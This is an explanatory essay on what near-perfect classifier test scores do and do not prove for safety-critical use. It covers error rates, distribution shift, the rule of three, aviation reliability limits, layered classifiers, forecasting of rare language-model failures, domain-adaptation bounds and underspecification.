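# From near-perfect accuracy on narrow classification tasks to safety-critical AI classification: what carries over and what does not

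## What a test score measures and what it is asked to prove

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories. A spam filter labels each email "spam" or "not spam"; the vision software in a self-driving car labels the shape ahead as a pedestrian, a bicycle or another vehicle. Modern classifiers learn from examples, and on small, clean collections of examples they now make almost no mistakes. The best-known collection is MNIST, a set of tiny images of handwritten digits. Scores on shared collections of examples have become the dominant way to evaluate machine learning models, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025).

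People sometimes cite near-perfect scores as evidence that AI deserves trust in places where a mistake can injure or kill someone. That inference is sometimes sound, but we can only judge when it is if we know what the score counts and what else must be true for it to justify that trust.

### Training, testing and the same-source assumption

Developers build a classifier from labelled examples, such as emails already marked as spam or harmless. During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. A good match on those same examples proves little, since a program could store them and look up the answers. So developers keep some labelled examples, called the held-out test set, out of training and use them only to measure the result. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this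 split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. When many teams compete on the same test set, it becomes a benchmark.

Using a test score to predict future performance assumes that the test examples and future cases come from the same source. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, illustrates this assumption with a cat door. A developer trains a cat detector on pictures of cats and dogs, builds it into a door that admits only cats, installs the door in a customer's home and never updates it. The test score predicts how the door will behave as long as the animals that approach it resemble those in the pictures.

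In statistics, a distribution is the whole range of possible cases together with how often each occurs. Data are in-distribution if they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accuracy on the Line* that low error on an ordinary test set provides a guarantee only about new in-distribution cases. They call this guarantee narrow because developers can seldom train on exactly the data a classifier will later be used on.

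### Counting the errors

Most classifiers produce a number before they produce a category. A spam filter might give an email a score of 0.75, meaning a 75% chance that it is spam, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the filter flags an email. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, part of a public machine learning course, describes the four possible outcomes. The table below counts them for the same filter at two thresholds, using an invented batch of 1,000 emails, of which 100 are spam.

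| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Spam flagged (true positives) | 95 | 99 |
| Spam missed (false negatives) | 5 | 1 |
| Harmless mail flagged (false positives) | 5 | 36 |
| Harmless mail let through (true negatives) | 895 | 864 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 96.3% |
| False-negative rate | 5% | 1% |
| False-positive rate | 0.6% | 4% |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. At the threshold of 0.5, the classifier is right on 95 spam emails and 895 others, or 990 out of 1,000. "Near-perfect accuracy" here means about 99% or more on a given test set. The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous cases that the classifier misses (5 of the 100 spam emails), and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags (5 of the 900 others). "Positive" only marks the class that the test is looking for, which in most of what follows is the dangerous one.

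Lowering the threshold reduces this filter's accuracy by almost three percentage points and cuts the missed spam from five emails to one. That is probably a bad tradeoff for email, since 36 legitimate messages now land in the spam folder, but it could be an excellent one for a cancer screen. Which error matters depends on the application, according to course notes from EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne. Readers can't tell from a single accuracy figure which threshold was chosen.

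Accuracy also depends on the base rate, the share of cases that are dangerous. In an example from Google, only 0.01% of the emails in an inbox are spam. A filter that never flagged anything would catch no spam but still be 99.99% accurate.

Researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to compare classifiers without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of dangerous cases caught against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. Google's *ROC and AUC* explains that the area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. Medical papers often call the same quantity the c-statistic.

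A model that ranks cases well can still lead to bad decisions. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes what happened to EuroSCORE, a formula that estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its c-statistic, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. Over the same period, actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. EuroSCORE still ranked patients about as well as before, but its calibration, the match between predicted risks and observed frequencies, had worsened. A surgeon who treated a 10% predicted risk as a warning line would have been relying on estimates that had become far too high on average.

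### Three ways the data can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train and test a classifier and the data it receives in use. The standard way to categorize shifts is by which part of the distribution changes. If *x* is the input (such as an email or a scan) and *y* is the correct label, the joint distribution can be factored in two equivalent ways, as *p(x) p(y|x)* or *p(y) p(x|y)*, where *p(y|x)* is the probability of a label given the input and *p(x|y)* is the probability of an input given the label.

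**Covariate shift** is a change in the distribution of inputs, *p(x)*, while the correct label for any given input stays the same. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. The correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat", but the drawing may look unlike anything in the training set.

**Label shift** is a change in the class proportions, *p(y)*, while the examples within each class look the same as before. The usual example is diagnosis, where a disease becomes more or less common over the year but causes the same symptoms. Suppose the spam filter from the table, still at a threshold of 0.5, is moved to a mailbox where one email in 1,000 is spam. Its two error rates don't change. Out of 100,000 emails, it catches 95 of the 100 spam messages and flags about 555 harmless ones. Its accuracy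 rises to 99.4%, even though only about one flag in seven is now correct, down from 95 in 100.

**Concept shift** is a change in what the label means, *p(y|x)*. Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, so a program that learned the word in one region will mislabel a picture of the same drink in another. Job titles and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness also change over time.

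Real changes often mix the three, and sometimes the classifier causes them. The same textbook chapter describes a hypothetical lender whose model links Oxford shoes to repayment and sneakers to default. The lender starts to approve everyone in Oxfords. Customers notice, and soon every applicant wears Oxfords without being any more creditworthy, so a model that was accurate before the lender acted on it no longer is.

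### From the score to the claim

Someone who argues from "99% on this test set" to "safe to rely on in this hospital" is claiming that the score is real, that the labels are right, that the hospital's data resemble the test data, and that the remaining errors are rare and mild enough. Any one of these claims can be false when the other three are true, so each needs its own evidence. A person who is 90% sure of each claim and treats them as independent should be only about 66% sure that all four are true.

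A test score can overstate a model's accuracy even when nobody has cheated. *Artificial Intelligence and Bioengineering Approaches for Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction*, a medical review, describes a common mistake. Laboratories often hold several bacterial samples from one patient, and a random split puts these near-copies in both the training and test sets, so the classifier is tested on cases it has, in effect, already been trained on. Splitting by patient avoids this. Another mistake is to try many versions of a model and report the best test result as the chosen model's score. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* warns that such scores tend to be too high. A similar problem can affect a whole research field. Critics cited by Hardt argue that teams competing on one fixed test set may end up fitting its quirks over the years.

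A test can only measure agreement with its labels, and some labels are wrong or disputed. This is called label noise, and it can affect the training data, the test data or both. Some of it is error. *Error-free Training for MedMNIST Datasets* (Deng, 2026) lists chest X-rays that appear twice in one dataset with different labels. Some of it is disagreement between experts. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study in which seven expert radiologists judged whether 100 chest X-rays showed pneumonia. All seven agreed on 52 images, one dissented on 24, two on 13 and three on 11, so about one judgement in eight went against the majority. An existing model had flagged half of the images as pneumonia, so experts may disagree less on everyday X-rays. If one of these radiologists had supplied all the labels, a classifier with 99% accuracy would be very good at imitating that radiologist, but we would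 need other evidence that it was equally good at finding pneumonia.

A test can be sound in other respects and still not resemble the conditions of use. Dive into Deep Learning describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. The start-up had samples from sick patients but had trouble recruiting healthy older men, so it used blood donated by university students as the healthy comparison. When it asked several of the textbook's writers to help build the classifier, they replied that a classifier could easily separate the two groups with near-perfect accuracy, but that it would be worthless. The groups differed in age, hormone levels, diet, alcohol consumption and many other factors unrelated to the disease. The labels could all have been correct, and the classifier would have scored very well on held-out samples from these groups, but it would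 have been little help to a doctor trying to determine whether a sixty-year-old patient was ill.

Age in this example is a shortcut feature, a property that correlates with the label in the dataset but may not do so elsewhere. Other shortcuts can be much harder to spot. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that learned to detect hip fractures from X-rays and reached a c-statistic of 0.78 on its test set. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture cases matched on age, sex, body mass index, recent falls and pain, the c-statistic fell to 0.67. When they also matched on hospital details, such as the scanner model and how urgently a doctor had ordered the scan, it fell to 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Much of the model's apparent skill at detecting fractures had come from information about the patient and how the hospital had ordered and taken the X-ray.

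In medicine, the usual check on this step is external validation, which means testing the finished classifier on data from a site, period or population that was not used to build it. Internal validation tests it on the same patient population it was built from, as an ordinary held-out test set does. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* cautions that readers may wrongly take "validated" as a sign of approval for clinical use.

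A high-stakes setting is one in which a single error can cause serious harm, and how rare errors must be there has little to do with what counts as a good leaderboard score. A cat door that is wrong once in a hundred visits occasionally lets in a dog, which does little harm. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the United States' scientific advisory body, describes a fatal classification error in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. An autonomous Uber car approached a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road at night. Its perception system kept switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object", and the car braked late and killed her. The number of decisions also matters. At 99% accuracy, a system that makes 10,000 decisions a day gets about 100 of them wrong every day, even if the score is valid, the labels are correct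 and the cases are typical. A classifier that is right 95% of the time may still be adequate if a person checks every flag and a missed case does little damage.

Researchers disagree about which of these steps deserves the effort. Deng argues that the way to dependable AI, above all in medicine, is to train models on narrow tasks until they make no errors, and sees no purpose in holding data back for a test. Miller and colleagues are optimistic but more cautious. They found that models with better scores on the original test set mostly do better on changed data too, so benchmark gains largely carry over, though with documented exceptions. Many medical statisticians hold that only tests at the place of use count in the end. Van Calster and colleagues argue that prediction models are "never truly validated" and recommend a local study before any hospital adopts one. *External validation of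 AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), a letter in *Nature Medicine*, goes further and proposes replacing external validation with recurring local validation.

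## How many correct answers a reliability claim needs

Even if every label in a test set is right and the test cases come from the same source as the cases a classifier will later handle, a perfect score does not rule out errors that are rare relative to the size of the test. An error that happens once in 50,000 cases, for example, will probably not show up in a test of 10,000.

### The rule of three

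Let *p* be the probability that a classifier gets a random case wrong. It gets one case right with probability 1 − *p*, and it gets *n* independent cases all right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher the error rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. By the usual convention, we reject any error rate that would have made a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest rate that survives solves

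(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. After *n* independent tests without an error, the error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence.

The MNIST digits come with 10,000 test images. A classifier that read all of them correctly could still have an error rate of 0.03%, or three in 10,000. One that made ten mistakes, for a score of 99.9%, could have a true error rate of up to about 0.17%. Claims about rarer errors need much bigger tests:

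| Error rate to rule out | Error-free cases needed | Time to check them at one per second, day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | about 8 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | about 5 weeks |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | about 95 years |

A single error in the run raises the requirement by more than half, to about 4.7 million cases for the one-in-a-million claim. The cases also have to be independent. Ten thousand video frames from one afternoon's drive contain much less information than ten thousand frames from separate drives.

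### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation faced this problem long before anyone proposed putting neural networks in aircraft. A common requirement for a system on a civil airliner is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even this rate implies about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and the system is only one of many on board.

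In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Testing one copy would therefore take more than a million years on average to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

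Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't shorten the testing time nearly enough. Butler and Finelli took failure data from six experimental programs, fitted a line to the fall in failure rate as programmers removed bugs, and extended it to the required rate. Finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing is enough. This could matter for some classifiers, since a program that screens a few cases a day can process millions of stored ones overnight. But they add that someone or something must also check whether each answer was correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

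Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a reasonable person should believe after watching a program run without failure. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees *t* hours of perfect operation should give even odds that the program will last another *t* hours. Even odds of surviving a billion hours therefore require a billion hours of evidence. An observer who wants even odds on a million hours but will test for only a thousand must already be close to that belief before testing. Evidence about how developers built the program can justify some of that initial belief, but Littlewood and Strigini calculated that it usually adds little.

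Both papers concern conventional software, but their statistics treat the program as a black box, so they apply to a neural network without modification. If anything, a neural network's reliability is harder to establish. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) explains that the designer of ordinary braking software decides in advance how the car will respond to its sensors, and reviewers can compare the code with those decisions. The designer of a neural network makes no such explicit decisions, so reviewers have less to check.

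Some engineers consider the conclusion too pessimistic. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say the limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and reject the fixed limits that other writers had attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical, but other doubts then become more important, including whether the "oracle", the mechanism that marks each answer right or wrong, is reliable. For a classifier, the oracle is the label. If one label in a thousand is wrong, a test can't confirm an error rate of one in a million, however long it runs.

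### Rare dangers and expensive mistakes

Most high-stakes classifiers are meant to detect something rare. Suppose one case in 100,000 is dangerous, and a classifier has 99.9% sensitivity (it catches 99.9% of dangerous cases) and 99.9% specificity (it clears 99.9% of harmless ones). In ten million cases, it will catch nearly all of the 100 dangerous ones, but it will also flag 0.1% of the 9,999,900 harmless ones. That is about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred will be real.

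That classifier could still be very useful. A case it flags has a one in 100 chance of being dangerous, up from one in 100,000 before screening, and a human reviewer has about 10,100 cases to look at instead of ten million. It is much less useful if an alarm automatically grounds a plane or locks someone's account. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. By the rule of three, the developer would need to test 300,000 harmless cases without a false alarm to demonstrate that rate.

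Sensitivity is harder to establish. Showing that a classifier misses fewer than one dangerous case in a thousand requires testing it on 3,000 dangerous cases without a miss. At the natural rate, a developer would have to check 300 million cases to find that many. Developers instead collect dangerous examples from elsewhere or make them up, so the test cases no longer come from the same source as the cases the classifier handles in use.

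Overall accuracy doesn't reflect any of this, or how much harm the errors do. Consider two screening programs that each process 100,000 cases, of which 100 are dangerous. The first misses all 100 and raises no false alarms, while the second catches all 100 but raises 100 false alarms. Both are 99.9% accurate, but if a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, the first program's errors do 1,000 times as much harm as the second's.

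The same cost ratio determines the threshold. Flagging a case makes sense when its probability of being dangerous, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceeds its probability of being harmless, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm. With a ratio of 1,000 to 1, this means flagging any case whose probability of being dangerous is above about 0.1%. The rule works only if the predicted probabilities are well calibrated, which EuroSCORE's no longer were.

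### How reliable are people?

People already do most dangerous jobs, so their record seems a natural standard. In *Humans are very reliable agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, alyssavance (2022) estimated how often people make fatal mistakes by combining accident statistics with guesses about how many chances to go wrong each activity involves.

| Activity | Record | Assumed chances to err | Implied rate of fatal error |
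|---|---|---|---|
| Driving in the US | 1 death per 100 million miles | 100 per mile | 1 in 10 billion |
| Commercial flights | a handful of fatal crashes in 40 million flights a year | 100 per flight | about 1 in 1 billion |
| Cosmetic surgery | 1 death per 300,000 operations | 200 per operation | 1 in 60 million |
| Shooting in the US | 500 accidental deaths per 10 billion rounds sold | 1 per round | 1 in 20 million |

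The post compared these rates with about 99.9% for the best models on MNIST and 99.997% for a text-generation system from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. By this count, human drivers were around five orders of magnitude more reliable than a very good deep learning model. alyssavance called the numbers rough estimates but was confident that any reasonable estimate would still show people to be far more reliable.

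The implied rate depends heavily on the third column. If a driver makes one critical decision per mile instead of 100, it rises to one in 100 million. A commenter called ArthurB objected that drivers don't make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile, but many small ones, and can usually correct a bad one with the next. Another commenter recalled reading that pilots make about one error every six minutes but have time to notice and fix it. If that's right, a two-hour flight contains some 20 errors, and only about one error in 200 million ends in a fatal crash. Pilots would then be extremely good at recovering from errors, even though they avoid them no better than a mediocre classifier does.

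I find this the most damaging objection to the comparison, because a road death follows a long series of uncorrected errors, while a misread digit is a single error.

The comparison would be fairer between a person and a whole system that can also slow down, look again or ask for help.

The writer Gwern Branwen argued that 99.9% on MNIST is "pretty much 100%", because many of the remaining digits are hopelessly ambiguous or mislabeled. alyssavance replied that this holds for reading digits but not for operating heavy machinery, and that researchers had designed most datasets and metrics with tasks like reading digits in mind. Both can be right, because ambiguous digits limit the accuracy that can be measured on MNIST, making it unsuitable for testing whether a model can achieve an error rate of one in a million.

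Ivan Vendrov suggested letting the model abstain. He guessed that existing networks could reach six or seven nines (one error in a million or in ten million) on MNIST if they answered "I don't know" for the most confusing 0.2% of digits. Another commenter doubted that this would work as easily on complicated tasks. By the rule of three, confirming Vendrov's guess would take between 3 million and 30 million fresh digits, and the MNIST test set has 10,000.

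Several replies attributed people's reliability to their surroundings. Surgery used to be much deadlier, and a century of work on roads and vehicles has made crashes rarer and easier to survive. One commenter suspected a selection effect, since tasks that people couldn't do reliably would not exist in their present form. JBlack answered that the source of the reliability may not matter to an employer, because people are still the safer choice even if their safety depends on training and procedures that an AI system can't use.

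### Safety integrity levels and unfamiliar inputs

Many industrial standards assign each function a safety integrity level, which corresponds roughly to a tolerable failure rate. Lohn compared these levels with the performance of AI systems. In aviation, the tolerable rates range from one failure in 1,000 hours to one in a billion hours, and in the car industry they begin at about one in a million hours. For equipment that operates only occasionally, the general standard IEC 61508 sets rates per use, from one failure in ten uses at the lowest level to one in 10,000 at the highest.

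In 2020 the best image classifiers failed on more than 1% of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, even when they could make five guesses per picture. That error rate meets the lowest level if failures are counted per use, but no level if they are counted per hour. At ten images a second, a classifier processes 36,000 an hour and would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to meet even aviation's most lenient level. The ImageNet scores are old, but the frame-rate calculation still applies. The calculation is somewhat harsh because it treats each misclassified image as a failure of the whole system, while a car that has a pedestrian in view for two seconds may recover from one bad frame.

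Those rates have to hold in the real operating environment, which will include inputs unlike the training data. Lohn proposed a new kind of integrity level that accounts for this. Certifiers would sort possible inputs into grades, from in-distribution to very far out-of-distribution, estimate how often each grade occurs, and set an acceptable failure rate for each. As a hypothetical example, if 99% of inputs are familiar and the classifier fails on one in a million of them, while 1% are unfamiliar and it fails on one in 100 of those, its overall failure rate is about one in 10,000. A test on familiar inputs alone would put the rate about 100 times lower.

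Lohn also tested how quickly performance falls as images degrade. He damaged 1,000 ImageNet pictures in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and blocked-out patches, and tested five standard networks on them without retraining. Accuracy mostly declined gradually, though many small patches, which resemble snow, hurt more than one large patch covering the same area. Lohn concluded that neural networks are less brittle than they are reputed to be. That's encouraging for ordinary performance, but 1,000 pictures give little information about error rates below 0.3%.

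Detecting unfamiliar inputs and abstaining helps when there is a safe alternative. For example, a driver-assistance system can hand control to an alert driver, which isn't possible in a car without a steering wheel.

### Do layers multiply reliability?

If one classifier isn't reliable enough, a developer can combine several. Suppose three classifiers each miss 1% of dangerous cases and any one of them can raise the alarm. If their errors are independent, the probability that all three miss a given dangerous case is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Car makers already use a version of this idea. According to Lohn, they can build a function at the industry's highest integrity level from two components rated at a much lower level, provided the components are properly independent.

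Now suppose that 0.5% of dangerous cases are hard, and that each classifier misses 90% of the hard cases and about 0.55% of the others. Each still misses 1% overall, so testing each one separately would give the same results as before. But about 0.36% of dangerous cases, or one in 274, now get past all three. The two extra layers cut misses by a factor of less than three, instead of the factor of 10,000 expected if the classifiers' errors were independent. The layers also add false alarms. If each independently flags 1% of harmless cases, together they flag almost 3%.

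Software engineers tested the independence assumption decades ago by having separate teams write the same program. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions processed a million inputs each, with an average failure rate of 0.07%. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen without teams copying each other, because some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, that input is more likely to be a hard one, so the next version is more likely to fail on it too. They also report that using several versions improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply.

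These were hand-written programs, but hard inputs exist for classifiers too, and classifiers trained on similar data seem especially likely to fail on the same inputs. Combining different kinds of evidence, such as camera and radar data, should help more than adding a third model that classifies camera images.

A developer would also need a lot of testing to establish that the layers fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine program versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, joint failures would occur about once in 10 billion hours. If the real rate were one in 10 million hours, a thousand times worse, engineers could test for 100 years and most likely never see a joint failure. The only direct evidence is a test of the whole stack. The rule of three applies again here, so the developer needs 3 million dangerous cases to show that all the layers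 together miss fewer than one in a million.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Researchers studying language models, the systems behind chatbots, have recently tried to learn more from small tests. The simplest approach is to multiply a measured failure rate by the expected number of uses. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does this with 9,000 responses per model to 90 prompts. One model produced gibberish in 6.1% of responses, while another produced almost none but failed to refuse 14.1% of the time, so the ranking of models can depend on what counts as a failure. The 9,000 responses are also not independent tests, because they repeat the same 90 prompts, and they reveal little about how a model would respond to a new one.

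Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a method that can work even when the test contains no failures. A pass-or-fail result doesn't distinguish a prompt that produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts from one that does so once in a billion, so they estimate the probability *p* that each prompt produces the harmful answer. They convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score tends to fall in a straight line as the score rises. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to predict the highest score in a much larger set of prompts.

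When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. The researchers never checked forecasts for sets of prompts more than a thousand times the size of the test, and they assumed that test prompts and later prompts came from the same source.

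Even with the same source, a small test can miss a whole kind of input. If one kind of prompt makes up one in 10,000, about 90% of tests with 1,000 prompts will contain none of it, yet a million uses will include about 100. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) analyzed the effect on the forecast in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. Random noise in the test scores usually makes the forecast too high, which is the safer direction, but a missing high-risk kind makes it too low because the forecast reflects only the kinds of prompt in the test.

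They demonstrated the problem with a game in which a language model must keep a password secret. Specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a simulated deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. The forecast also failed on real users' chatbot prompts that were labeled toxic in the dataset. For all eleven models tested, it underestimated the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word.

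Schwarzer and Niekum argue that a better forecasting formula can't solve this if a model's behavior on common inputs carries little information about its behavior on rare ones. They retrained the model so that its worst cases would fall closer to the line. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. But the training used large sets of prompts that included the rare attacks, and the researchers tested the result only on the kinds of task they had trained on. Developers can't yet use the method to prepare for a kind of failure they don't know exists.

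## What theory says when the data change

The rule of three only works if later cases come from the same distribution as the test cases. This condition fails when a new user installs a spam filter trained on other people's email, because no two people receive the same mix of mail. In domain adaptation, the branch of learning theory that studies such changes, the source domain is the distribution of the training and test data, and the target domain is the distribution of cases in use. How much a low test error implies about the target domain depends on how the two domains are related.

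### An upper limit on the error in use

The best-known result is a bound that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to any classifier *h* from a fixed class, such as all linear classifiers that use the same list of words:

target error of *h* ≤ source error of *h* + ½*d* + λ.

An ordinary held-out test estimates the source error. The divergence *d* measures how different the two domains are for classifiers of this class. Two classifiers from the class may disagree with each other more often in one domain than in the other, and *d* is twice the largest such difference in disagreement rate over all possible pairs. The last term, λ, is the error of the best joint classifier, which is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in the class achieves. It is small if one classifier could do well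 in both domains.

The proof compares *h* with the best joint classifier, *h*\*. Wherever *h* is wrong in the target domain, either *h*\* is also wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement in the target domain exceeds their rate in the source domain by at most ½*d*. In the source domain, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these terms gives the bound.

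Suppose ½*d* is 20 percentage points and λ is 5 percentage points. A classifier with a source error of 1% then has a target error of at most 26%. If the developer cuts the source error to 0.1%, the limit falls to 25.1%. This tenfold improvement on the test set lowers the limit by less than one point, though it would lower the limit tenfold if the other two terms were zero.

Developers can estimate the divergence without target labels by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better it does, the further apart the domains are. They can't estimate λ this way. Ben-David and colleagues note that anyone with enough labelled target data to measure λ accurately wouldn't need to adapt a source classifier.

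The bound is an upper limit, so a high value doesn't predict a high error. Ben-David and colleagues compared it with real errors in classifying Amazon reviews as favorable or unfavorable, with clothing as the target domain and other products as the sources. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above one half, the error rate of a coin flip. More distant sources did lead to more errors on clothing reviews, though, so the distance was useful for choosing a source even when the value of the bound was not useful.

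The full bound also includes a correction for estimating the divergence from a finite sample. With 5,000 unlabelled reviews per domain and a linear classifier using 1,600 words and word pairs, this correction is about 10, or 1,000%. Reducing it below one percentage point would take more than ten billion reviews per domain.

### Choosing the wrong classifier by test score

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin-lesion classifier that relied strongly on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they judged cancerous, so it would not be there if the classifier were used before a doctor examined the patient.

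In a simplified version with invented numbers, one program uses only the lesion's appearance and is right 90% of the time everywhere. Another checks only for ink and is right 99.9% of the time in the dataset. On a test set of 10,000 images, the appearance program makes about 1,000 mistakes and the ink program about 10, so a developer who chooses by test accuracy picks the ink program. In use there is no ink, so that program classifies every lesion as harmless. If half of the lesions are cancerous, it makes 5,000 mistakes in the next 10,000 cases, about five times as many as the appearance program would make.

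A model that can use both features has the same problem. If the two features err independently, they disagree on about 10% of the cases in the dataset, and ink is right in 99% of those disagreements. The rule with the highest test score therefore always follows the ink.

The Ben-David bound doesn't help with the choice either. For a class containing only these two programs, λ is 20%, since the appearance program errs 10% of the time in each domain. The programs disagree on 10% of cases in the dataset and 50% in use, which makes ½*d* about 40 points. The bound therefore limits error in use to 60% for the ink program and 70% for the appearance program, although their true errors are 50% and 10%. The ink program gets the lower limit because ½*d* and λ are the same for every classifier in the class, so ranking classifiers by the bound is the same as ranking them by source error.

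Whether choosing by test score does any harm depends on the numbers:

| Appearance, everywhere | Ink, in the dataset | Ink, in use | Program with the better test score | Its accuracy in use | The other program's accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | 50% | Ink | 50% | 90% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 10% | Ink | 10% | 90% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 95% | Ink | 95% | 90% |
| 90% | 85% | 50% | Appearance | 90% | 50% |
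| 99.95% | 99.9% | 50% | Appearance | 99.95% | 50% |

The second row could describe a clinic where doctors mark the lesions they have cleared. In the third row, doctors nearly always mark cancers before the program runs, and relying on ink is the better choice. If ink were still 99.9% accurate in four clinics out of five but useless in the fifth, the two programs would do about equally well on average. In the last two rows, the shortcut is harmless because it is weaker than the real feature in the dataset too.

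Experiments with planted shortcuts show the same pattern. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimization on three text datasets, each with three kinds of shortcut. Invariant risk minimization uses data from several environments and favors features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. In all nine combinations, ordinary training scored 2.2 to 11.7 points higher on data like the training data, but 6.9 to 58.1 points lower when the shortcut's relation to the label was reversed.

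Reversing a shortcut is a severe test, and a milder change would probably reduce performance less. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), special training methods clearly beat ordinary training only when the planted correlation was extreme. In those cases, the ordinary model relied completely on the shortcut and did worse than chance after the reversal. The special methods still did much worse than a model trained on data without the shortcut.

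*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for a simple type of model, a trade-off between reliance on a shortcut and error on in-distribution test data. Using the shortcut can be the right way to get a good test score, so a better optimizer or more data from the same source won't remove this trade-off.

### Equal scores and different behavior

In the last row of the table, the appearance program should make about 5 mistakes on a test of 10,000 images and the ink program about 10. The ink program would still make fewer mistakes by chance roughly one time in ten. If the two programs had the same accuracy, the test would give no reason to prefer either.

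D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. In one of their examples, a simulated epidemic, infections at first grow at a rate that depends on how fast the disease spreads minus how fast people recover. Many combinations of the two give the same growth rate and fit the early data equally well, but they can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

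For their main image experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the network's starting values and other random choices during training. Their average accuracy was 75.9% on the ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the same images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images was little help in predicting how it would rank on the pixelated ones.

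All 50 copies did badly on pixelated images, so most of the drop in accuracy came from the change in the data rather than the random seed. The spread was also much smaller for other changes. When the researchers altered the brightness, accuracy averaged 60.7%, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. Underspecification seems to matter a lot for some shifts and very little for others, and a developer can't tell which from the ordinary test.

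Models with the same average accuracy can also disagree about individual cases. Two of the ResNet copies gave different answers on 16% of ImageNet images and on 51% of images in ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. For a larger model with 86.2% accuracy on ImageNet, the figures were 6% and 25%. Two near-perfect classifiers that are each right on 99.9% of in-distribution cases can differ on at most 0.2% of them, but this does not limit how often they differ on other data.

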